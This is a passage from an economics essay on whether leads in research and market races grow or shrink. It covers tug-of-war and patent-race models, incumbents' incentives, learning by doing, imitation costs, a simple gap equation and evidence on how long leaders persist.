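When both competitors stay in a race, whether the lead grows or shrinks depends largely on which one tries harder. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) compares the efforts of two competitors whose progress depends partly on luck. It finds that the leader works harder than the follower, which tends to widen the gap, and that efforts rise as the gap closes.

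Harris and Vickers's main model is a tug-of-war. Two players fight a series of battles, and the first to get a set number of victories ahead wins the prize. A player can lose its lead, and the contest can go on indefinitely. They also studied a race in which each player has its own distance to cover, and got the same results under certain conditions.

### Why the leader has more at stake

*Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War* (Karagözoğlu, Sağlam and Turan, 2020) completely solves one version of this contest. A player's chance of winning a battle equals its share of the total effort in that battle. An effort of *e* reduces a player's payoff by *e*²/2, and the players do not discount the future. The table applies the paper's formulas to a contest in which the first player to get three battles ahead wins a prize of 100.

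| Lead | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader wins next battle | Leader wins contest | Leader's expected profit | Follower's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.35 | 3.35 | 50% | 50% | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| One battle | 3.68 | 2.34 | 61% | 76% | 52.6 | 7.6 |
| Two battles | 3.11 | 1.25 | 71% | 93% | 81.6 | 1.4 |

A leader that is one battle ahead tries harder than the follower because it has more at stake. Its expected profit will be 81.6 if it wins the next battle and 24.5 if it loses, a difference of 57.1. The follower's will be 24.5 if it wins and 1.4 if it loses, a difference of only 23.1.

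The difference between these stakes is 34, which is also the difference between the players' combined profit when they are two battles apart (83) and when they are level (49). These two differences are always equal, so the leader has more at stake than the follower whenever the two of them together are better off with a wider gap than with a narrower one. Here the prize is 100 either way, so the difference in combined profit comes entirely from the cost of effort. Together, the players expect to spend 51 before the contest ends if they are level and 17 if they are two battles apart.

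Combined effort falls as the gap widens, from 6.7 to 6.0 to 4.4. The leader tries hardest when it is one battle ahead, so in this version only the follower always works harder as the gap closes. But the follower never gives up. Even when it is two battles behind, it wins 29 percent of the next battles and 7 percent of the contests.

The follower keeps trying when luck can affect who wins. Konrad and Kovenock (2005) remove luck in *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War* by assuming that whoever spends more on a battle wins it for certain. Effort then concentrates on at most two neighbouring positions. Karagözoğlu and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the players spend heavily on the first battle and the winner takes the rest without further effort. As in ε-preemption, a small lead is then enough to end serious competition.

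Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, studied a two-stage race like that of Fudenberg and colleagues, but with equally difficult stages and firms that choose how fast to work. Suppose the prize is 100 and a firm that wants a hazard rate of *p* a year has to spend 1 + 50*p*² a year. With no discounting, their equations give this pattern:

- At the start, each firm spends about 8 a year.
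- When one firm finishes the first stage, it raises its spending to about 9, and the other cuts its spending to about 4.5.
- If the other firm catches up, both raise their spending to about 24.

The follower cuts back because it has less to gain. At the start, a breakthrough would have put it in the lead, a position worth about 60. Now a breakthrough would only draw it level, which is worth about 32. A weaker rival lets the leader relax, but being closer to the prize gives it a reason to hurry. Grossman and Shapiro prove that the leader always works harder than the follower, and that both speed up if the follower catches up. They cannot prove that taking the lead makes a firm speed up, but it usually did in their simulations when the follower stayed in the race. No follower in those simulations worked harder after falling behind.

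### Protecting a profit or replacing it

The competitors in these models earn nothing until the race is over. A leader that already sells a product must also consider its current profit, which can make it try harder or less hard than a newcomer.

Suppose a monopoly is worth 100, but if a newcomer gets the next patent, the two firms will split the market and each be worth 30. The incumbent would pay up to 70 for the patent, since it would lose that much if the newcomer got it. The newcomer would pay only up to 30. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982. Salant (1982) summarises their thesis in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* as a claim that a monopolist that is bad at research may still outspend more efficient rivals to win the patent. Economists call the incumbent's advantage the *joint-profit effect* because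 it comes from the combined profit the two firms would lose by competing.

Now suppose the innovation creates a monopoly worth 100 for whoever makes it, and the incumbent's present monopoly is worth 40. The newcomer gains 100, but the incumbent gains only 60 because the new profit replaces the old one. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, traces this *replacement effect* to a 1962 work by the economist Kenneth Arrow.

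Gilbert and Newbery assume an incumbent that does nothing will lose its monopoly to the newcomer, while Arrow assumes it faces no competition and will keep its present profit.

A single innovation can produce both effects. Suppose a product costs 60 to make, and customers buy 100 − *P* units at a price of *P*. A monopolist charges 80, sells 20 units and earns 400. If a new process cuts the cost to 40, the monopolist charges 70, sells 30 units and earns 900. A newcomer with the new process has to charge just under 60 to keep the old monopolist from undercutting it, and earns about 800 on 40 units.

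A monopolist safe from competition therefore gains 500 from the new process, less than the newcomer's 800. If the monopolist would otherwise lose the whole market, it gains 900, more than the newcomer.

Between these extremes, the comparison depends on how soon a newcomer is likely to succeed. If the sums above are present values at an interest rate of 10 percent, the old monopoly earns 40 a year. If the incumbent does no research and newcomers have a hazard rate of *h*, its monopoly is worth 40/(0.1 + *h*). At a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, that is 200, so the incumbent would gain 700 from having the process now. Its gain reaches the newcomer's 800 at a hazard rate of 0.3. In this example, the incumbent has more to gain than a newcomer only if it expects one to succeed in less than about three years and four months on average.

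The joint-profit effect disappears if the innovation is big enough. If the new process cut the cost to 10, its owner would charge 55 even without a rival, and the monopolist could not make a profit at that price using the old process. Arrow called such an innovation *drastic*. A newcomer would earn as much from it as the monopolist would, so the monopolist could never gain more than the newcomer, and would gain less if its old profit was worth anything.

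Reinganum showed in 1983 that when the date of success in a patent race is uncertain, the incumbent invests less than each challenger. Etro (2004) explains in *Innovation by Leaders* that if anyone can enter the race, the incumbent may do no research at all. The lead would then change hands with every innovation. Etro finds this hard to reconcile with how much research real monopolists do.

His own explanation is that incumbents can commit to research before others enter, for instance by building laboratories. If entry is free, newcomers keep joining until entry is no longer profitable. Any research the incumbent does therefore displaces an equal amount of research by newcomers, and its old product lasts just as long on average whether or not it does this research. This removes the replacement effect, so the incumbent invests more than any newcomer. But if the number of challengers is fixed,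 an incumbent that commits first does even less research than it otherwise would, because this encourages its rivals to slow down too. An incumbent's incentive to invest therefore depends on how easily others can enter, as well as on how much it earns now.

Salant objects that Gilbert and Newbery implicitly assume nobody can sell a patent. In the first example, a newcomer that won the patent could sell it to the incumbent for any price between 30 and 70. The monopoly would survive, but the newcomer would have a much stronger reason to do the research. Salant finds that if newcomers can sell their patents, those that are better at research always win the race. The joint-profit effect may therefore preserve a company's hold on a market but not its lead in research.

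### Which way the gap drifts

When firms compete repeatedly, the gap between them can widen and narrow many times. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, asked which is more likely when two firms earn profits throughout the contest. They found that the firms tend to move towards positions where their combined payoff is larger. The joint-profit effect is one reason, since a dominant firm and a weak one often earn more together than two equal firms that compete fiercely.

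A lead can also tend to shrink if the two firms earn more in total when they are level. Suppose they serve mostly different customers, and each improvement in quality adds less profit than the last. They might earn 40 each when level, but 50 and 20 when one is ahead. The follower would then gain 20 by catching up and the leader would lose only 10, so the follower would have more reason to try harder.

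The combined payoff also depends on what the firms spend on research. In the tug-of-war above, a wide gap saves both players money because the end is near, which Budd and colleagues call an endpoint effect. They also found that expectations about spending can be self-reinforcing. If both firms expect to spend heavily when they are far apart, a wide gap is expensive for the pair, which gives the follower a stronger reason to close it. In some of their simulations, this made the follower work harder than the leader even though every other effect favoured the leader.

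Athey and Schmutzler (1999), in *Innovation and the Emergence of Market Dominance*, looked for general conditions under which leaders invest more. For any number of firms that think only about the current period, they found that three conditions are sufficient:

1. One firm's investment makes its rivals' investments less valuable.
2. Each improvement adds more to a firm's profit than the one before.
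3. Improvements do not become much more expensive as a firm gets further ahead.

Many standard models of competition meet the first two conditions because successful firms sell more. Cutting the unit cost by $1 saves $1,000 for a firm that sells 1,000 units, but only $100 for a firm that sells 100. This advantage of scale differs from learning by doing, in which a firm's costs fall as it produces more.

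The third condition is the most likely to fail in a research race. Suppose a new process brings the unit cost down to 40, and developing it costs every firm the same. A leader with a unit cost of 45 and sales of 300 units would save 1,500. A follower with a unit cost of 60 and sales of 100 units would save 2,000. The follower would gain more despite selling a third as much, because its unit cost would fall by 20 and the leader's by only 5.

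Athey and Schmutzler also find that their result is less reliable when firms look ahead and can change their plans as the race develops, especially with more than two firms. It is most reliable when firms are short-sighted or must fix their investment plans well in advance.

Doraszelski reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about patent races. In his model, past research keeps contributing to a firm's chance of success, so the leader can rely on what it has already learned, and the follower eventually works harder. A rough calculation for a firm working alone shows why extra effort helps more when a firm knows less. If its accumulated knowledge already gives it a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, raising the rate by 0.1 cuts its average wait from 2 years to 1.7. If its knowledge gives it a rate of only 0.1, the same increase cuts the wait from 10 years to 5.

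This is not true at every point in the race. If each addition to knowledge is worth more than the last, a follower may work less than the leader early on. Doraszelski also finds that when a rival's knowledge increases, a firm works harder if it knows a lot itself and eases off if it knows little. Total spending is not always highest when the firms are level.

Doraszelski's conclusion differs from Grossman and Shapiro's because his model treats knowledge differently. In their model, a firm has to finish one stage before it can start the next, and its past efforts within a stage do not count. In his, knowledge builds up smoothly, and a firm with very little of it can still make the discovery. Doraszelski thinks his model fits some real contests better. When the chip maker Transmeta introduced a low-power processor in 2000, Intel, the established company, promised a version of its own chip to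 match it within about a year. This example shows that a firm can try harder when it is behind, but not how often firms do.

### Competing hardest when level

In some industries, a follower has to master the leader's technology before improving on it, so it has to draw level before it can take the lead. Philippe Aghion, Christopher Harris, Peter Howitt and John Vickers modelled this *step-by-step innovation* in 2001.

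Suppose two firms each earn 10 a year when they are level. If one moves a step ahead, it earns 40 and the other earns nothing. If it moves two steps ahead, it earns 45. A level firm can gain 30 a year by taking a step, while a leader gains 5 by moving further ahead. A follower that catches up gains 10 at first, plus the chance to compete for the lead later. Research is most intense when the firms are level because the next step then changes their profits most.

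Tougher competition between level firms can make a lead last longer. If price cutting reduces each level firm's profit from 10 to 2, a level firm gains 38 by taking the lead, but a follower gains only 2 at first by catching up. Level firms therefore try harder to get ahead, and once one does, its rival has less reason to close the gap.

An experiment by Aghion, Stefan Bechtold, Lea Cassar and Holger Herz (2018) supports both parts of this argument. Stronger product-market competition increased investment by firms that were level and reduced it by firms that were behind, according to Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025).

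### Prizes along the way

A follower may also keep working because it gains something from progress even if it never wins the race. Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, analyse a race in which each player needs to win a certain number of battles, and each battle carries a small prize of its own. In research, this prize might be a discovery the firm can use in its other products. As in their tug-of-war, whoever spends more on a battle wins it.

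Suppose both players value the final prize at 100 and each battle pays 10. Their formulas give three different kinds of battle:

- If the players are level, each fights as if the battle were worth 110, and each has an even chance.
- If one player is a single victory ahead, the leader fights for 110 and the follower for only 10. The follower wins 4.5 percent of the time.
- If the gap is two victories or more, both fight only for the 10, and each has an even chance again.

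A follower that is far behind wins half its battles, because the leader can lose some and stay ahead. But when the follower gets close, the leader defends its position. If the leader needs two more victories and the follower needs four, the follower wins the final prize only about 2 percent of the time. Raising the prize for each battle to 50 increases the follower's chance to about 7 percent.

Konrad and Kovenock conclude that even a large lead does not fully discourage the follower. This is true in that the follower still makes an effort and still has a chance of winning a battle. But the example shows that a follower can keep competing, and often win battles, without being much of a threat to the leader. A run of victories by a follower is therefore weak evidence that it is about to take the lead, at least while it is so far behind that the leader does not respond.

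### Races in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can test these predictions directly, because the experimenter sets the prizes, the costs and the starting positions. Most experiments only partly support the theory.

In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2001) tested Harris and Vickers's model of a multi-stage patent race. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. The size of the gap mostly did not affect investment as the model predicted. Level competitors invested more near the end of the race, as predicted, but Zizzo suspects this was part of a general tendency to invest more as they made progress.

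*Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) reports an experiment on races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes to the costs and rewards should have determined whether the players kept competing or one of them gained a lasting lead. The players were much less sensitive to these changes than predicted. In most versions, one player tended to become entrenched as leader, and total research fell.

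Investment was highest when the players were close together, but Breitmoser and colleagues found that little of this was because close rivalry made people work harder. A model in which people usually choose the better options but sometimes make mistakes fitted the results well.

Kassab and Xie provide the most detailed evidence on how people behave at different distances. They tested a version of Fudenberg and colleagues' race in which firms choose their steps at the same time. Their 94 participants each ran ten two-person races, for a total of 470. In each round, a player could invest nothing, one point at a cost of 0.2, or two points at a cost of 0.8. If both players invested, each got an extra point from the other's research. The first to reach 16 points won a prize of 20.

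Some pairs started level, and others started two or four points apart. In half the races, the player who was behind started near the finish, with eight points, and in the other half players started farther away. Average effort was highest when players were level, at about 1.7 points a round. Leaders averaged about 1.5 and followers about 0.9. Players who started in the lead won about 95 percent of the time.

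The predicted pattern, in which a follower two points behind quits and the leader slows down, appeared only gradually as the gap widened.

| Gap | Followers investing two points | Followers investing nothing | Leaders investing two points | Followers' average | Leaders' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two points | 61% | 21% | 73% | 1.40 | 1.70 |
| Three points | 47% | 33% | 44% | 1.15 | 1.41 |
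| Four points | 31% | 53% | 51% | 0.78 | 1.47 |

Followers who were two points behind tried almost as hard as leaders. Those four points behind tried about half as hard, and those five or more points behind nearly always gave up. This pattern makes the results easier to reconcile with Zizzo's, because the difference in effort between leaders and followers comes largely from followers who are well behind.

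Trying hard did not usually help the followers. If both players invested two points, both advanced by three, and the gap stayed the same. Mostly it reduced the profit the two players made together. In the longer races that began with a gap of two points, pairs lost about 20 percent of the profit they could have made, although in theory they should have lost none.

A tug-of-war experiment by Cary Deck and Roman Sheremeta (2015) also found more persistence than the theory predicts. According to Karagözoğlu and colleagues, players spent less than predicted on the first battle and more on the later ones, which in theory should have been almost uncontested.

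The clearest evidence for increasing dominance comes from a different kind of experiment. In *Self-Reinforcing Market Dominance*, Halbheer, Fehr and colleagues (2008) gave participants firms with low, medium or high production costs. Participants chose how much to invest in reducing those costs before the firms competed in a market. The lower a firm's initial costs, the more its participant invested. The differences in investment were larger than in the theoretical equilibrium because participants generally overinvested, and those with the lowest-cost firms overinvested most.

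Halbheer and colleagues chose conditions that favour the leader. Every firm paid the same for a given cost reduction, so followers had no cheap way to catch up. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to the advantage of scale that Athey and Schmutzler describe, but it does not show that this advantage is stronger than the forces against it in real markets. As their model predicted, total investment was also the same whether the firms started with equal or unequal costs, so evenly matched firms do not always do the most research.

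These experiments usually rely on students playing for small sums, which may explain some of the persistence. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, the prize was worth 5 Canadian dollars, and a follower who started two points behind and fought to the end could lose about one dollar at most. With so little at stake, a player may carry on for the pleasure of competing, or because there is little else to do during a two-hour session. A company that could lose its whole research budget has more reason to stop.

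The players also learned, and their choices were closer to the theoretical ones in the second half of the session. Firms rarely run the same race ten times, so their early mistakes may matter more. But firms can also hire experts and take months over a decision that a participant makes in a minute.

Small stakes are less of a problem for comparisons within an experiment. The same people, playing for the same money, tried much harder when they were two points behind than when they were four behind. That is good evidence that distance discourages followers, although companies might give up at a quite different distance. The experiments also leave out much of what could decide who tries harder in practice. Every player knew the rules, the prize and the exact score, and nobody could hire a rival's staff, raise more money or find a different use for the research.

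## How learning widens a lead and copying narrows it

The gap between two competitors can change even when both try equally hard. It may widen because being ahead gives the leader more experience to learn from, or narrow because the follower can study what the leader has already done.

### Learning from production

Learning by doing lowers a firm's costs because its staff find out what goes wrong in production and fix it. For example, as much as 90 percent of the early output of a new memory chip can be faulty, but the failure rate can fall below 10 percent with experience, according to *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994). Irwin and Klenow studied 32 firms and seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992, and estimated that costs fell by about 20 percent each time a firm's experience doubled.

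If unit cost falls 20 percent each time experience doubles, it is proportional to *E*^(−0.32), where *E* is experience measured in units produced. A firm that has made 200 million chips then has unit costs 20 percent below those of a rival that has made 100 million. It can therefore charge less, sell more and gain experience faster than the rival, which may widen its lead.

Whether learning widens a lead depends on prices. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, analysed two firms that sell similar products to one buyer after another. They define "increasing dominance" as the leader being more likely than the follower to win the next sale. In a stronger version, the leader's chance also rises with the length of its lead. Both versions hold if the firms care either very little or a great deal about the future.

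The result for short-sighted firms holds because the firm with lower costs can offer a better price. Firms that look ahead also count the value of the experience a sale brings, and the follower sometimes has more to gain from it. A leader that has reached the bottom of its learning curve learns nothing from another sale, while the follower may still have a lot to learn. Cabral and Riordan construct examples in which neither version of increasing dominance holds, even though a firm needs only two sales to learn everything.

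Learning can also make the early part of a race expensive. Lanier Benkard, an economist who has studied the aircraft industry, points out that manufacturers have to sell new models for less than they currently cost to make while they learn to build them more cheaply. Cabral and Riordan find that when the stronger version of increasing dominance holds, both firms would be better off without learning, though society gains from it. If firms can avoid their fixed costs by leaving the market, a leader may have a reason to price low enough to drive its rival out.

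The learning curve limits how long an early start is useful. Suppose the two chip makers above each make another billion chips. They have now made 1.2 billion and 1.1 billion, and the leader's cost advantage has fallen from 20 percent to about 3 percent. To keep the full 20 percent, the leader would have to go on making twice as many chips as its rival. Learning by doing therefore helps the leader most when its lower costs win it many more customers.

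### Forgetting

Firms also lose experience when workers leave or production slows. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Benkard studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner. The labour needed for each plane rose again after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, which a simple learning curve cannot explain. He estimated that the company lost about 39 percent of its stock of experience each year, and that experience with one version of the plane was only partly useful for making another.

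When experience is lost this quickly, recent production matters much more than total production. If two firms make the same number of planes from now on, the gap in their experience shrinks by 39 percent a year, to about 8 percent of its original size after five years. If doubling experience cuts costs by 20 percent and halving it reverses that saving, a leader that stops production for a year would return with costs about 17 percent higher.

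*Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics*, by David Besanko, Ulrich Doraszelski and colleagues (2010), shows that forgetting can make a lead more durable. In their model, a firm that has made enough sales has nothing more to learn, so without forgetting even a slow follower eventually catches up. When firms can forget, a follower that makes too few sales loses experience and its costs rise again. This gives the leader an extra reason to cut prices, since every sale it wins maintains its own experience and denies the follower a chance to do the same.

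Besanko and colleagues find that learning and forgetting together can produce anything from a modest lead to almost complete dominance. The same costs and rates of forgetting can lead to more than one of these outcomes, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Forgetting hurts whichever firm sells less, which is usually the follower unless something interrupts the leader's production.

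### Learning that leaks

A firm may also learn from its rivals' production. Irwin and Klenow measured this by defining each firm's experience as its own output plus some fraction of every other firm's. They estimated the fraction at about 0.3, so a firm learned over three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one.

The table shows how such a leak would change the example above, in which the leader has made 200 million chips and the follower 100 million.

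| | Leader's experience | Follower's experience | Leader's cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 200 | 100 | 20% |
| Each learns from the other at a rate of 0.3 | 230 | 160 | 11% |
| Other firms have also made 600 million chips | 410 | 340 | 6% |

The last row is closest to the real industry. A typical firm's rivals had together made more than three times as many chips as it had, so Irwin and Klenow conclude that firms learned more in total from others than from their own production. Yet an extra chip benefited its maker far more than it did any other firm, so firms had a strong reason to compete for sales.

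Knowledge leaked between firms in different countries about as much as between firms in the same country. The results suggest that foreign firms would also have learned from Japan's subsidies to its chip makers, which many Americans feared during the trade disputes of the time could create a lasting lead. Experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next, and had a noticeable effect in only two of the seven generations. Each new generation therefore let followers start again nearly level, at least in production experience.

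These estimates are indirect, because Irwin and Klenow had no data on firms' costs and inferred them from prices and market shares, using a standard model of how firms compete. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later analysis of memory chips, finds smaller learning effects after accounting for firms making several products at once. It also finds that learning is fastest early in a product's life. According to the slides *Industrial Policy, International Spillovers, & Semiconductors*, no rigorous evidence on learning in the chip industry had appeared since Irwin and Klenow's study, although the industry had changed a great deal.

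The estimates also don't show how knowledge gets out. Rivals may hire each other's staff, form joint ventures or take products apart. Some of the leakage is deliberate. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) explains that engineers often need know-how that nobody has published, and the people most likely to have it are engineers at competing firms. Working it out alone can be slow and expensive, so engineers have a good reason to ask their rivals.

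### What an imitator saves

Followers can also copy a particular product. The best-known evidence on the cost of copying comes from a 1981 study by Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, which Mansfield describes in detail in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. They collected figures on 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, legal imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long.

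An imitator can skip much of the research, because it already knows that the product works and that people want it. It still has to decide on a detailed design, build a prototype or pilot plant, buy equipment, and start production and marketing. The study counted all of these costs, so the saving depends partly on how much of the original cost went on research. The saving varied widely. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent of the original amount.

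For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. Mansfield says this was often because the innovator's patents did not disclose the know-how it had gained from years of work on related products. A rival can therefore struggle to make a product even when it can easily inspect it.

The averages probably understate one advantage of imitation. Followers can wait to see which products succeed, while innovators also pay for failed projects, and comparing one product with its copy leaves out those costs. Another weakness is that nobody had yet copied 14 of the 48 products, so Mansfield and his colleagues relied on the innovating firms' estimates for these.

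Patents often failed to prevent copying. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, found that about 60 percent of the patented innovations studied had imitators within four years. Firms estimated that patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 percent overall and about 30 percent for prescription drugs. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper by forcing the innovator to reveal information it had kept secret.

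Imitators also finish sooner if they start sooner. Mansfield later collected data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how the product or process worked within about a year.

Suppose an innovator needs five years from the start of research to the launch of a product, and decides to develop it after two. An imitator needs 70 percent as long, or three and a half years. If it hears about the decision 12 to 18 months after it is made and starts immediately, its product arrives 18 to 24 months after the original. If it waits for the launch, its product arrives three and a half years after the original. But a firm that starts early has less to copy, so it may need longer than the average imitator.

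The innovators in the sample went ahead even though they knew others could copy them. Some had a well-known brand or another advantage that discouraged imitators, but more often they expected to make enough money before copies appeared. Mansfield also found that the largest firms tended to have a smaller share of the market in industries where copying was cheap, as one would expect if copying erodes leads, though other differences between the industries could have contributed.

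### The skill needed to copy

A firm that cannot understand a leader's knowledge gains little from access to it. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called the ability to recognise, absorb and apply outside knowledge *absorptive capacity*. In *Innovation and Learning* (1989) and *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they argued that firms develop it largely by doing their own research. Research therefore helps a firm use other people's knowledge as well as produce new knowledge.

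Their model expresses this as

*z* = *M* + γ(θ*R* + *T*)

Here *z* is the amount a firm adds to its knowledge, *M* is its own research, *R* is its rivals' research and θ is the share of *R* that leaks out. *T* is knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities. The firm can use only a fraction γ of the leaked research and *T*, and γ rises with the firm's own research.

Suppose the leader does 24 units of research a year, half of it leaks, and there is no other outside knowledge. A follower that does 12 units of its own research and can use 80 percent of what leaks gains 12 + 9.6 = 21.6 units of knowledge. If it cuts its research to 6 units and can then use only half of what leaks, it gains 6 + 6 = 12. Its total falls by 9.6 units because it loses 6 units of its own research and 3.6 units of the leader's that it can no longer use.

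When discoveries leak to rivals, a firm has less reason to make them but more reason to do the research that lets it use its rivals' discoveries. Cohen and Levinthal found some support for this theory in data on American manufacturers. Firms' research spending responded more strongly to useful knowledge from the basic sciences than from the applied sciences, and they reasoned that basic science is harder for a firm to absorb without doing its own research. The evidence is indirect, because they inferred firms' ability to absorb knowledge from their research spending and did not measure it.

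Leaks narrow a gap only when the follower gains more from them than the leader does, which is likely if the follower has more left to learn. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, both gained equally.

### One equation for both forces

A simple equation can combine the forces that widen a gap with the copying that narrows it. Let *g* be the level gap, *a* the leader's own rate of progress and *b* the follower's. Suppose also, as in Gan's model, that the follower gains from copying in proportion to the gap, at a rate β. Copying here includes every way of learning from the leader, from hiring its staff to distillation, in which a developer trains one AI model on the outputs of another. The gap then changes at the rate

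d*g*/d*t* = (*a* − *b*) − β*g*

The first term widens the gap if the leader's own work is more productive, for example because of its experience. The second term narrows it. The gap stops changing when the two terms balance, which gives a steady lag of

*g*\* = (*a* − *b*)/β

In a made-up example, the leader advances 24 points a year, the follower advances 12 through its own research, and β is 1.5 a year, so copying closes about 12.5 percent of the gap each month. The steady gap is (24 − 12)/1.5 = 8 points. The leader covers 8 points in four months, which is the calendar lag. At this gap, copying adds another 12 points a year to the follower's progress, so it keeps pace with the leader.

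| | *a* | *b* | β | Steady gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 24 | 12 | 1.5 | 8 points | 4 months |
| Copying is half as fast | 24 | 12 | 0.75 | 16 points | 8 months |
| Leader is twice as fast | 48 | 12 | 1.5 | 24 points | 6 months |
| Both are twice as fast | 48 | 24 | 1.5 | 16 points | 4 months |
| Follower's research is 50% faster | 24 | 18 | 1.5 | 4 points | 2 months |

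Doubling the leader's speed gives it the largest gap in points, but halving the speed of copying gives it the longest lead in time. A faster leader opens a wider gap, but each point of that gap represents less time, and the follower has more to copy. The calendar lag is (1 − *b*/*a*)/β years, so it can never exceed 1/β, which is eight months here, however fast the leader goes.

Speeding up can gain the leader more time than secrecy does. Halving the copying rate β always doubles the calendar lag, but doubling the leader's speed *a* more than doubles the lag if the follower's own speed *b* is over two-thirds of the leader's original speed. With *b* at 20, for example, the lag starts at 1.3 months. It rises to 2.7 months if β is halved and to 4.7 months if *a* is doubled.

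The equation also shows how a gap approaches its steady size. If it starts at *g*₀, then after *t* years it is

*g*(*t*) = *g*\* + (*g*₀ − *g*\*)e^(−β*t*)

The difference between the gap and its steady value therefore halves every 0.69/β years, or about five and a half months in the starting case. If the two competitors start level, the gap grows to 4.2 points after six months, 6.2 after a year and 7.6 after two years. If the follower starts 20 points behind, the gap shrinks to 13.7, 10.7 and 8.6 points over the same periods.

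An observer might expect the lead to keep growing in the first race and the follower to overtake in the second, yet both races have the same competitors and end with the same gap. A trend over a year or two is therefore poor evidence about where a race is heading unless one also knows whether the trend is slowing.

Changes in the rate of copying also take time to affect the gap. If the leader becomes more secretive and halves β, the gap eventually doubles from 8 points to 16, but it is only 12.2 after one year. If the leader stops advancing, the follower takes about five and a half months to catch up, compared with a calendar lag of four months.

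So far the leader's speed has been constant, but learning by doing may make it depend on the lead. Suppose each point of lead adds *k* points a year to the leader's progress. The steady gap becomes (*a* − *b*)/(β − *k*). With *k* at 0.5, it rises from 8 points to 12. If *k* reaches 1.5, learning cancels copying and the gap grows by 12 points every year. Above that, the gap grows faster and faster. The gap therefore settles only if an extra point of lead helps those copying the leader more than it helps the leader. For chips, *k* would probably fall over time, because each doubling of experience takes longer than the last.

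### What the equation leaves out

The equation treats *a*, *b* and β as fixed, but competitors can change them. How hard they choose to work affects *a* and *b*, and a leader can affect β by making its products harder to copy. These choices also depend on each other. *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2019) considers two identical firms, each of which can launch a new product first or wait and imitate the other. Both hurry to be first if imitation is expensive, but if it is cheap enough, each waits for the other and the product arrives late.

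Easier copying may therefore slow the leader as well as help the follower. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues find that firms are more likely to wait when demand is growing fast and is hard to predict, because these conditions already give them a reason to delay. At one intermediate cost of imitation, the firms neither rush nor hold back, and their combined profit is highest.

A follower may also need a minimum level of skill or equipment before it can copy at all. The equation assumes that a follower twice as far behind copies twice as much, but a laboratory that has fallen far behind may no longer understand the leader's work. Suppose the follower in the starting case can absorb no more than 10 points a year. It needs 12 to keep pace, so the gap keeps growing, eventually by 2 points a year. Absorptive capacity creates a similar danger for a follower that tries to save money by relying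 on copying. If it halves its own research and β falls from 1.5 to 1 as a result, the steady gap grows from 8 points to 18. With β unchanged, it would grow only to 12.

In the equation, copying can bring a follower closer to the leader but never put it ahead, because there is nothing left to copy once the two are level. The follower overtakes only if its own rate of progress exceeds the leader's. In practice, copying can help it do this. An imitator that pays 65 percent of what the innovator paid has money left for its own improvements, and it may start from a better design because it has seen the innovator's mistakes. If it uses these savings to raise *b* above *a*, it will take the lead, and the old leader can then copy it.

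## How long firms have kept technological leadership

Theory alone cannot show which of the forces described so far is usually strongest. The history of industries can help, but only if we first work out how long leads would last if only luck were involved.

### Leads that last by chance

Suppose a firm is 10 percentage points of market share ahead of its closest rival, and the gap moves at random by about 3 points a year, with no tendency to grow or shrink. The leader has a better than even chance of staying in front for 23 years. If it did, people looking back might credit its management for a lead that lasted by chance.

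Sutton (2007), in *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate*, tested whether leaders keep their position longer than chance would predict. He collected annual market shares for the leading firms in 45 narrowly defined Japanese manufacturing industries over 23 years, starting in the mid-1970s. Japan suited the test because its firms rarely merged. For each industry, he repeatedly drew at random from the observed changes in share to estimate how often a leader would lose its position by chance alone.

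Over 23 years, rivals overtook the original leader in 18 of the 45 industries. In simulations based on chance alone, they did so in about 25, and the 95 percent range went no lower than 19.2. Leaders therefore had some advantage beyond luck, but it kept only about seven more of them in first place.

That advantage seems to belong to some industries and not others. In the ten industries where the lead changed hands in the first five years, later changes were about as frequent as chance predicts, while in the other 35 they were less frequent. Sutton also found that in industries whose leader never lost its place, narrow gaps tended to widen again while wide ones shrank slightly. This pattern resembles a steady lag, but it arises partly because the group excludes any industry where a narrow gap went on to close.

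Eight of the 18 fallen leaders regained first place and held it to the end of the period. *Key elements of long term market leadership*, an Advertising Research Foundation (ARF) summary of work by Peter Golder, Julie Irwin and Debanjan Mitra, reports that brands that lost the lead almost never regained it. Across 125 product categories between 1921 and 2010, half of the leading brands lost the lead within 12 to 52 years, depending on the period and the type of product. The findings may differ partly because Sutton used annual figures, while the long-run data of Golder and his colleagues record the leaders in only seven of those years. A brand that lost its lead for three years and then recovered might never appear in their data to have lost it.

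### Firms that were first to sell

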